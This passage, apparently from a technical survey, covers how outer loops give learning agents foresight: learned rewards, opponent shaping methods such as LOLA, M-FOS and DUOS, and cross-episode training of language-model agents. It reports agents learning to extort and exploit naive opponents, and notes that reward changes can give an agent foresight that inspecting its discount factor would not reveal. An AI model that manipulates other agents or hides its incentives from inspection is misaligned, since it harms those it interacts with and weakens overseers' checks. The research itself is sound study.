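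Starting too many runs from late states made the outer updates so noisy that training sometimes collapsed. Huang and colleagues therefore had the learned optimiser imitate a hand-designed one at first. Their best version then outperformed AdamW, a standard optimiser, on every image and language task they tried. Muon, another hand-designed optimiser, did better than theirs on the largest language model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. These experiments involved no agents or rewards, so they show that an outer loop can account for effects later in training, but not how doing so affects an agent's discount factor.

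Other work makes the meta-gradient more accurate for a given number of updates. The usual shortcut differentiates through only the last few updates. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) replaces this with an approximation that has a tighter error bound. Suppose there are ten updates, the inner learning rate times the maximum curvature is 0.1, and the shortcut keeps the last three updates while the approximation keeps three terms. The error bound is then about 126% of the final gradient's size for the shortcut and 2.4% for the approximation. But a more accurate derivative does not add updates to the outer objective, so the meta-gradient still misses effects that appear after the tenth update.

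Larger computers and better software also help. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used meta-gradients to learn a whole update rule from hundreds of agents running in parallel, and saved memory by recomputing intermediate results and moving parameters off the main processors. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids differentiating through the learning process, because such derivatives can explode when two agents learn together. One-update methods are still used, though, and *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using one to tune a coefficient in the inner loss.

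### Rewards learned over a lifetime

An outer loop can produce a far-sighted agent without changing γ if it can change the reward. In the self-play-in-time game, suppose it adds a bonus u each time the agent cooperates, while still scoring the agent on the original rewards. The average inner update becomes

$$\alpha\, q(1-q)\left(\gamma + u - \tfrac12\right).$$

The bonus and the discount factor have exactly the same effect on the policy. A learner with γ = 0 and a bonus of 0.6 learns to cooperate as quickly as one with γ = 0.6 and no bonus, and the meta-gradient is the same for u as for γ. The can-collecting robot's overseer supplied foresight in a similar way, but here the outer loop finds the bonus without needing a person who understands the task. Checking γ in the training code would not reveal the change.

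In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested a more elaborate version. Their outer loop trained a neural network to produce an intrinsic reward, which the inner loop maximised in place of the task's own reward. Each agent's lifetime began with a random policy and spanned many episodes. The inner loop used standard policy gradients within each episode, so it never credited an action with anything that happened in a later one. The outer loop scored the reward network on the task reward the agent collected over its whole lifetime.

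A lifetime could include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only a limited number and trained a separate value function to estimate the return over the rest of the lifetime. The reward network also received the agent's full history, including earlier episodes. The policy could carry information from those episodes only through its updates.

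One environment contained three objects whose values were fixed within a lifetime but differed between lifetimes. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, object B between −0.5 and 0, and object C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged a new agent to try A and C in separate episodes, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C was better. In another environment, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The reward encouraged it to visit new locations only until it found the goal.

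The agent most clearly sacrificed immediate reward when the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward network began to give negative rewards for the behaviour that was still earning the most. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted faster once the values had changed. The network had learned the timing of the swaps from earlier lifetimes, so its rewards prepared the agent for a change beyond the current episode.

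Agents with the learned reward did better than agents with the task reward alone or with a standard exploration bonus. That comparison is uneven, since only the learned reward could incorporate experience from earlier lifetimes. A stronger test replaced the lifetime return in the outer objective with the return of a single episode. The resulting rewards were less effective in three of the four environments. Trying object A can lower the return in the current episode, so an outer loop that counts only that episode penalises exploration that raises returns in later episodes.

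The learned reward also worked for agents it had not been trained with, including Q-learners, agents whose movement controls were reversed, and agents that could move diagonally. The foresight is therefore in the reward network, and a new agent can acquire the same long-term behaviour from it even if a developer discards the policy and the inner learning algorithm. By contrast, policies trained directly by another meta-learning method did well in the original environment but poorly after the controls were reversed.

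### Selection on rewards and learning rules

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar arrangement, with natural selection as the outer loop. An animal learns during its life from what it finds rewarding, while selection shapes what its species finds rewarding over many generations. When two animals interact, however, the benefit of cooperation goes to the other animal rather than to the cooperator's later self.

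Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, with b greater than c. If a player's internal reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's, even a myopic learner cooperates when w > c/b. But selection depends only on the player's own payoff. In a population of such cooperators, each receives b − c, while a rare player with w = 0 defects and receives b, so selection removes the concern for others.

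Now suppose that each player meets, with probability r, a partner who inherited the same rewards, and otherwise meets a random partner. A rare defector then receives (1 − r)b on average, so cooperation survives if r > c/b. In the self-play-in-time game, the partner is the agent's own past, so r = 1 and selection favours cooperation whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. An outer loop that sets the rewards of separate agents does not guarantee this.

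Another solution is to make rewards depend on the partner's behaviour. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, modelled pairs of players who meet repeatedly, learn by reinforcement, and inherit how rewarding they find each outcome of the game. Rewards that make mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tended to be evolutionarily stable. Players with these rewards can learn to cooperate with each other and to stop cooperating with a defector. Rewards that lead to constant defection were often stable too, and rewards for helping regardless of the partner's behaviour evolved only under special conditions.

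Selection can also act on the learning rule itself. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) studied selfish learning, in which a player adjusts its strategy to increase its own payoff. They found that it is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games when selection acts on long-run payoffs. Selection favours rules that also take the other player's payoff into account. A player whose rule ignores its own payoff in some updates can therefore earn more in the long run, because its behaviour changes what the other player learns.

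If the outer loop sets γ instead, it has to raise γ enough for cooperation between the two learners to be stable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for players that remember the previous round. A strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects permanently, requires γ > c/b, where c is the cost of cooperation and b is its benefit. Pavlov, which returns to cooperation after both players defect, requires γ > c/(b − c). When b = 3c, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2.

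With the payoffs of the self-play-in-time game, c/b is 1/2, so Pavlov would need γ > 1, which is impossible. Permanent retaliation needs only γ > 1/2, but Geng and colleagues find that it becomes unstable when γ is high and exploration is rare. An outer loop that raises γ past 1/2 would therefore make a single agent cooperate with its later self, but might not sustain cooperation between two agents with the same payoffs.

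Cooperation can be more secure when the environment responds to the players' actions. Geng and colleagues consider a game with a good state and a poor state, in which cooperation produces a smaller benefit in the poor state. Any defection leads to the poor state, and mutual cooperation restores the good one. Cooperating in both states is stable when γ exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the difference between the two benefits. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 4 in the good state and 2 in the poor one, the threshold is 1/2. An outer loop that raised γ above this threshold could sustain cooperation even if neither player remembered what the other had done.

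## Repeated games between agents that learn

In the self-play-in-time game, the benefit of cooperating arrives at the next step because the agent plays against its own past. When two separate agents play each other, the benefit depends on how the other agent responds and, in the longer run, on what it learns. An agent may gain by giving up reward for many rounds if this teaches its opponent a policy that brings the agent more reward later. Researchers call this opponent shaping and have also tried it with language models.

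In research on repeated games between learning agents, "myopic" can also describe an agent that looks only a few of its opponent's updates ahead, or none at all, even if it values later rewards within the game almost as highly as immediate ones. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.96 can therefore be myopic in this sense. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) applies the word to agents that follow the gradient of their payoff and so make only small, local changes to their strategies.

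### Reciprocity and extortion

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play the dilemma for many rounds and can respond to what happened before. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs for each player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 |
| **Defect** | 0 | −2 |

A player who cooperates loses 1, and the other player gains 2. Adding 1 to every payoff and halving the result gives the rewards of the self-play-in-time game.

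The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players get −1 each per round, and two players who always defect get −2 each. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player lowers a player's reward by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, so it increases the discounted return when γ is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the self-play-in-time game. Mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection can both be equilibria of the repeated game, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and a learner may settle on either.

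Reciprocity can also favor one player. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes William Press and Freeman Dyson's discovery that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs. An extortion strategy uses this relation to take a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

A small example shows how. Suppose player 1 always defects after player 2 defects, and cooperates with probability $a$ after player 2 cooperates. If player 2 cooperates in a fraction $y$ of rounds, the long-run payoffs per round are

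$$\text{player 1: } -2 + (2-a)\,y, \qquad \text{player 2: } -2 + (2a-1)\,y.$$

As long as $a$ is above 1/2, player 2 does best by always cooperating, and the payoffs are then:

| Player 1 cooperates after cooperation | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| always (tit-for-tat) | −1 | −1 |
| 5 times in 7 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| just over half the time | about −0.5 | about −2 |

In the middle row, player 1's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times player 2's, however often player 2 cooperates. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* calls the ratio of these gains the extortion factor and treats tit-for-tat as the case where it equals 1.

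If player 1 can count on player 2 to keep learning, tit-for-tat is not its most profitable strategy. Player 1 can withhold nearly half of its cooperation and still leave player 2 with a reason to cooperate. The same holds to some extent with people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computers. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

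### Why naive learners defect at γ = 0.96

A naive learner treats the other player's policy as fixed and adjusts its own to increase its return. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners with γ = 0.96 and exact gradients. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 they would get from constant defection.

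The discount factor was high enough for cooperation, but the learners' policies did not reward it. Let player 1 cooperate with probability $a$ after player 2 cooperates and $b$ after player 2 defects. Cooperating costs player 2 one point now and brings $2\gamma(a-b)$ in the next round, so player 2's return changes with its probability of cooperating at the rate

$$2\gamma(a-b) - 1.$$

At γ = 0.96, cooperating earns a higher return than defecting only if $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 0.52. The gap is rarely that large when both policies are random, so both players start learning to defect. Neither takes into account that by reciprocating more it could teach the other to cooperate.

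If player 2 has γ = 0, the expression is −1 whatever player 1 does, so reciprocity cannot teach a gradient learner that ignores the next round. This kind of opponent shaping works only on opponents that are far-sighted enough within the game, and the methods below don't show how an outer loop would overcome an opponent's discount factor of zero. A Q-learner with γ = 0 might still cooperate for a while through correlated estimates, as in the pricing studies, but this doesn't require shaping.

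### LOLA looks one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), maximises the return that player 1 would get after player 2's next update. It assumes that player 2 is a naive learner with learning rate η, whose parameters will change by

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two players' expected discounted returns. Player 1 then tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. For small updates, and with δ as player 1's own learning rate, this gives

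$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The term $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1$ is the naive update. The last term combines how much player 1's return depends on player 2's policy with how player 1's policy changes the direction of player 2's update. It moves player 1 towards policies that teach player 2 to act in player 1's interest.

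The simple players from above show why this leads to tit-for-tat. Let player 2 cooperate with probability $y$ and adjust $y$ directly, and let γ be close to 1. The two parts of the update then move player 1's probabilities in proportion to these amounts:

| | Naive term | Term that LOLA adds |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ (after player 2 cooperates) | $-y$ | $+2\eta(2-a+b)$ |
| $b$ (after player 2 defects) | $-(1-y)$ | $-2\eta(2-a+b)$ |

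The naive term lowers both probabilities, which leads to constant defection. LOLA's extra term raises $a$ and lowers $b$, so player 1 becomes more responsive. If all the probabilities start at 1/2, $a$ rises when η is above 1/8.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the gradients from play, they averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat 66% of the time. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

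"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also reports results for LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's policies from their actions.

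LOLA's assumption about its opponent is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape the opponent without adapting to being shaped themselves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found an extreme case in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. A crash gives each player −100. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86 because each went straight, expecting the other to learn to swerve.

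Foerster and colleagues tried to correct the assumption by having one agent model its opponent as a LOLA learner. The agent gained nothing from this against a LOLA opponent, and both players' payoffs fell slightly, so a better model of how the opponent learns did not lead to more cooperation.

### M-FOS treats each episode as one step

Lu and colleagues call LOLA myopic because it anticipates only the opponent's next update. Their own method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), extends the horizon to 100 updates by treating the opponent's learning as a game of its own. Each step of this outer game is a whole episode of the inner game:

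1. M-FOS observes both players' latest policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
2. The two players play the episode, and M-FOS receives its return as a reward.
3. The opponent updates its policy, and the next step begins.

M-FOS learns to maximise the summed return of all 100 episodes, so it can accept a poor return in one episode to change what the opponent does in later ones. It doesn't need to differentiate the opponent's learning rule, although in small games it receives the opponent's policy as input.

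In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with γ = 0.96 inside each episode, the average payoffs per round were:

| M-FOS's opponent | M-FOS | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, LOLA got only −1.30 in the same tests, compared with −0.51 for M-FOS. M-FOS's score is close to the most it could get from an opponent that receives −2, the payoff any player can secure by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The naive learner took only one gradient step after each episode, so it never caught up with these changes and scored below −2.

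Lu and colleagues then tried an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate a near-perfect response to it. M-FOS could no longer exploit the delay, so it learned extortion instead. It scored −0.71, about what a player earns by cooperating in 5 of every 7 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

The result against LOLA depended on how M-FOS searched for its strategy. Lu and colleagues tried two search methods and reported the better score. A genetic algorithm, which selects and mutates whole networks, found the strategy that exploits LOLA. PPO, a policy-gradient method, ended close to mutual cooperation, with scores of −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA. Both methods maximised the same sum over 100 episodes, so the difference in outcome did not come from the length of the horizon.

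Two M-FOS agents also needed a gradual training schedule. When they train together, each is an independent learner in the outer game, and Lu and colleagues note that such learning is unstable and depends heavily on how the agents are initialized. They therefore began by training every agent against naive learners only, then slowly raised the probability of meeting another M-FOS agent. Lee and colleagues report that in the released code, the probability of meeting a naive learner falls from 1 to 0 over the first 667 of 1,024 updates. With this schedule, M-FOS agents learned to play mostly tit-for-tat with each other. The schedule gave them experience with opponents that can be taught, but did not lengthen the horizon, which was 100 episodes throughout.

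### COALA-PG corrects the weight on later episodes

Summing returns over many episodes does not guarantee that training weights later episodes properly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that arises because naive learners usually update after a batch of B episodes played in parallel. A single action directly affects its own episode but supplies only about 1/B of the data for the opponent's next update, which then changes the opponent's play in all B episodes of the next batch.

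Their method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), is a form of REINFORCE that takes this into account. It multiplies the gradient for each action in episode $b$ by

$$\frac1B\left(R_b^{\text{rest}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right),$$

where $R_b^{\text{rest}}$ is the return from that action to the end of its own episode, and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is the return of the later episodes in parallel game $b'$. It then adds up the results for all actions.

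Suppose there are B = 16 games, and an action lowers the return of its own episode by 1 but raises the later return in each game by 0.1. The total effect is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so COALA-PG makes the action more likely. A policy gradient that follows each game separately counts only −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so it makes the action less likely. It sums rewards over the whole series of episodes but gives the current episode too much weight, so its effective horizon is shorter than the full series.

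Meulemans and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural networks that remember play across episodes. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents got their opponents to cooperate in the early episodes and exploited them towards the end. When they trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, which overweights the current episode, the agent defected from the start and received less reward. They attribute M-FOS's earlier success in Lu and colleagues' experiments partly to the use of exactly calculated returns and simple policies.

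Another experiment used a simplified version of CleanUp, a game in which two players harvest apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Cleaning the river takes time away from harvesting, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. COALA-PG agents benefited by getting naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples for both players.

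When Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents in a group that also contained naive learners, the COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other. This result needs independent confirmation. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from its description, since no code was available. Their version learned to exploit naive learners but failed their test for reproducing the results from mixed groups.

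### FURTHER waits for the opponent to settle

Even looking 100 updates ahead may not be enough. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer et al., 2022) classifies any method as myopic if it looks a fixed number of updates ahead or discounts later rewards. The paper's method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This objective depends only on the behaviour the agents finally settle into, so rewards received while the opponent is still learning don't affect it.

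In the repeated game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. The learning method FURTHER played this game against a Q-learner that at first favoured Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and received no reward until the Q-learner's estimated value for Stravinsky fell below its value for Bach. From then on, FURTHER received a reward of 2 per round. LILI, an earlier method that models the opponent's learning but maximises discounted return, often settled for Stravinsky.

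If Stravinsky gives FURTHER a reward of 1 per round, as in the usual version of the game, waiting W rounds is worthwhile for a discounting agent only when $2\gamma^W > 1$. For a wait of 100 rounds, γ has to be above 0.993. Kim and colleagues tried many discount factors with LILI, but it never matched FURTHER, partly because its learning became unstable as γ approached 1.

This is one of the clearest cases in which a longer horizon makes an agent give up immediate reward for a later gain. But FURTHER gained by getting the outcome it preferred, and the two players would have attended a concert together either way.

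### DUOS learns an update rule

M-FOS learns which policy to play next, whereas DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, learns a rule for updating a policy. Each agent starts with a random policy and plays a series of 20-round matches. After every match, a neural network takes the agent's own record of play as input and outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The input includes the opponent's actions, but not the opponent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

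The outer loop trains this network to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. In basic training, the agent meets naive learners in 40% of lifetimes, copies of itself in another 40%, and opponents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect in the rest. Lee and colleagues then add opponents they trained specifically to exploit the rule.

The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In tests of 50 matches against a naive learner, both players cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS earned 4.39 per round, compared with the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

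Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final policy alone could explain this. They restarted the same naive learners from the same initial policies and had them play every match against DUOS's final policy, held fixed. The naive learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS earned 1.37. The final policy does well against an opponent that already cooperates, but it cannot make a naive learner start cooperating. This is strong evidence that DUOS's changing behaviour in earlier matches taught the naive learner to cooperate, and that the outer loop had learned to make this happen.

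DUOS also cooperated with copies of itself. The copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole lifetime and 99.8% in the final rounds, including when Lee and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs. This result says much less about horizons, because of how the outer loop scored self-play. It credited each copy with the average of both players' returns:

| | Average payoff of the two players |
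|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 |
| One cooperates | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 |

On this measure, cooperating raises the score immediately, whatever the other player does. There is no dilemma left, and even a learner with γ = 0 would cooperate.

Lee and colleagues justify this scoring when they describe a version of DUOS trained only in self-play. If both players use the same rule in a symmetric game, raising their average return also raises each player's expected return. This is correct for an outer loop that trains both players together, but two developers who train their agents separately have no reason to use such a score. The results against naive learners don't have this problem, because the outer loop in those experiments credited DUOS only with its own return.

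In the Coin Game, DUOS did not learn to shape its opponent. The game has too many states for the rule to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues let the rule choose a multiplier between −1 and 1 for each of nine situations, depending on which coins the players last took. The inner loop scaled its REINFORCE update by these multipliers. After training, the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so the rule was practically identical to ordinary REINFORCE. The outer loop still scored the agent over its whole lifetime, but that score had almost no effect on how the agent learned.

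Lee and colleagues suspect that the multipliers are too limited a tool for shaping an opponent, which fits the earlier condition that an outer loop must be able to change whatever produces the behaviour. But this may not be the whole explanation. The version trained only in self-play used the same kind of multipliers and earned about 0.075 per step in the Coin Game, compared with 0.014 for copies of the main version. So the multipliers allow some cooperation when the outer loop scores both players jointly.

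### When far-sighted agents meet each other

In Lee and colleagues' tournament, agents that look many updates ahead mostly did not cooperate with each other, which suggests that a longer horizon does not lead to cooperation by itself. M-FOS and SHAPER, which both maximise return across many episodes, averaged 1.42 and 1.35 per round against each other, much closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. M-FOS and the rebuilt COALA-PG did even worse, with 1.25 and 1.18. All three methods had trained only against naive learners. DUOS won the tournament with an average of 2.18, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Its best result by far was 3.96 against the naive learner.

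Looking further ahead can even reduce cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of agents with an improved version of LOLA and varied how many of the opponent's updates each agent anticipated. Agents that anticipated only a few updates learned to cooperate, while those that anticipated 20 ended up with low rewards. These agents had learned to extort each other rather than to defect unconditionally. When the researchers froze one of the policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

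Two players who use the simple extortion strategy cooperate 5 times in 7 after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. They always answer each other's defections by defecting, so cooperation dies out and both end up with −2. If both continue to learn, though, each has a reason to change, because the other still rewards cooperation, since 5/7 is more than 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents that had first learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

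According to Meulemans and colleagues, LOLA with 20 look-ahead updates misses this second influence because each agent simulates an opponent that has already made many naive updates, and so has moved far from the policy its real opponent is playing. With only a few updates, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one, and the agent also learns how to respond to another extortioner. When the researchers added an ordinary naive gradient, which responds to the opponent's actual policy, agents that looked many updates ahead did better.

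The mix of opponents mattered just as much. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also included naive, short-sighted learners reached cooperation. Without naive learners, no agent's policy changes quickly enough for the others to see the effect of reciprocating. Naive learners make reciprocity profitable, and extortion isn't profitable when other learning-aware agents are present.

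In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate without naive learners or a separate outer loop. The agents played episodes of 100 rounds and used a neural network that could use the whole history of the episode. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed policy, and was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

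Both of the learning algorithms they tried led to cooperation between the learning agents. One was a standard policy-gradient method, and the other used a model that predicts how the game will continue. Weis and colleagues traced the process in three further experiments:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to work out its opponent's policy during an episode and to adapt to it, without any change to its parameters.
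2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to their parameters.

Adaptation within an episode replaced the naive learner's updates as the inner loop. It took place inside the network, and ordinary training served as the slower outer loop.

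Weis and colleagues then removed parts of this set-up while keeping the 100-round episodes. When learning agents trained only against each other, they ended in mutual defection. However, this comparison also left out the initial training on games between random policies, so it does not show which change mattered. A cleaner comparison kept the varied opponents but told each agent at the start of the episode whom it was facing, and mutual defection returned. An agent with that information can use one policy for each fixed opponent and another for learning agents. It does not need to infer its opponent's policy from the opponent's behaviour, so it no longer has to adapt in the way that made the agents open to each other's influence.

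## Language-model agents trained across episodes

Developers have begun to train language-model agents on several attempts at the same task, with a reward for the whole series. The model's parameters stay the same between attempts, but it can read a record of its earlier attempts. A failed first attempt can therefore raise the total reward if it reveals something useful for the second.

As in Weis and colleagues' experiments, the inner loop is the model's adaptation to the written record, and the outer loop is training. In the self-play-in-time game, REINFORCE with γ = 0 pushed the policy back towards defection between outer steps. Adaptation to the record has no reward of its own, so it does not counteract the outer loop in this way. These experiments can therefore show that a long-horizon outer loop produces far-sighted language-model agents, but not that it can overcome a myopic base learner.

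### Credit for later attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give an agent up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting state, and stop when it succeeds. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. Their method, LaMer, gives an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ the return

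$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary discounted return from that action to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a whole later attempt, and N is the number of attempts, which are numbered from zero. The cross-episode discount factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is separate from the discount factor within an attempt. Setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to zero would make training episodically myopic. Jiang and colleagues mostly set it to 0.6.

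They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model trained with GiGPO, the strongest single-attempt method they tried. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent had solved by each attempt. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| | First attempt | By the second | By the third |
|---|---|---|---|
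| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

LaMer's early loss on MineSweeper was worthwhile under its own objective, which discounts a success by a factor of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ for each earlier attempt. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ at 0.6, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, and LaMer averages 0.60 compared with 0.54 for GiGPO. The same results would put LaMer ahead on MineSweeper for any $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ above about 0.36, and on WebShop for any value above about 0.33.

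LaMer's lower first-attempt scores may reflect less practice rather than a trade-off in favour of exploration. To equalise the total number of attempts, Jiang and colleagues gave GiGPO 24 separate attempts at each task and LaMer eight series of up to three, so GiGPO had three times as much practice at first attempts. But the pattern across tasks favours the exploration account. LaMer's first attempts were worse only in MineSweeper and WebShop, where the agent cannot see everything it needs to know. They were no worse in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible and there is less to gain from exploring. Comparing first-attempt scores at different values of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ would be a better test, since the amount of practice would stay the same.

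A higher cross-episode discount factor did not always help. By the third attempt, agents did best with 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop, and with 0.9 on MineSweeper.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented ORBIT, a method that rewards a model for the number of successes in three attempts, with no discount between attempts. They trained models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. On the third attempt, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games. The same model with single-attempt training solved 45% and 21%, and the untrained model solved 22% and 27%.

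After failing a maze once, ORBIT agents visited an average of 4.69 new positions on the second attempt, compared with 4.11 for agents trained with ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning and 1.64 for the untrained model. Single-attempt training therefore accounts for most of the increase in exploration. The prompt also includes a statement that the model will face the same task several times and an instruction to use what it learns, so the foresight does not come from the reward alone.

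Lin and colleagues also trained models of three sizes. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, could do worse than smaller ones on the first attempt but did best on the third. The researchers suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information. But for this comparison they picked the version of each model that succeeded most often on the third attempt. This selection is a small outer loop of the kind Carlsmith describes, and it could itself favour models that do badly at first.

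*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies cross-episode training to agents that search for information.

### MAGE rewards improvement between attempts

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, put more weight on the last attempt. The reward for each attempt is its improvement on the previous one, so over three attempts the rewards add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3,$$

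where $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the results of the three attempts. Under this objective, an agent that loses twice and then wins does as well as one that wins every time. Yang and colleagues say that the agent has no incentive to do well in the first two attempts.

The actual updates use a cross-episode discount factor of 0.6, which stops the terms from cancelling, so the first attempt still affects the updates. The table shows how much each result contributes to the credit for an action in the first attempt, leaving out discounting within attempts.

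| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| MAGE, counting each later improvement once | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| MAGE, using the formula in the paper | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 |

The two MAGE rows differ because the paper's formula adds the full return of each later attempt, which already includes the attempts after it. With the same discount factor, both rows give the last attempt much more weight relative to the first than LaMer does.

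Yang and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B and three attempts. They tested it on Sokoban, WebShop, the household tasks of ALFWorld, and two two-player games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (a simplified three-card poker game). The baselines included prompting-only methods, methods that add an external memory, single-attempt reinforcement learning, and LaMer. The best-performing baselines are shown here, with final success rates in percent.

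| | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
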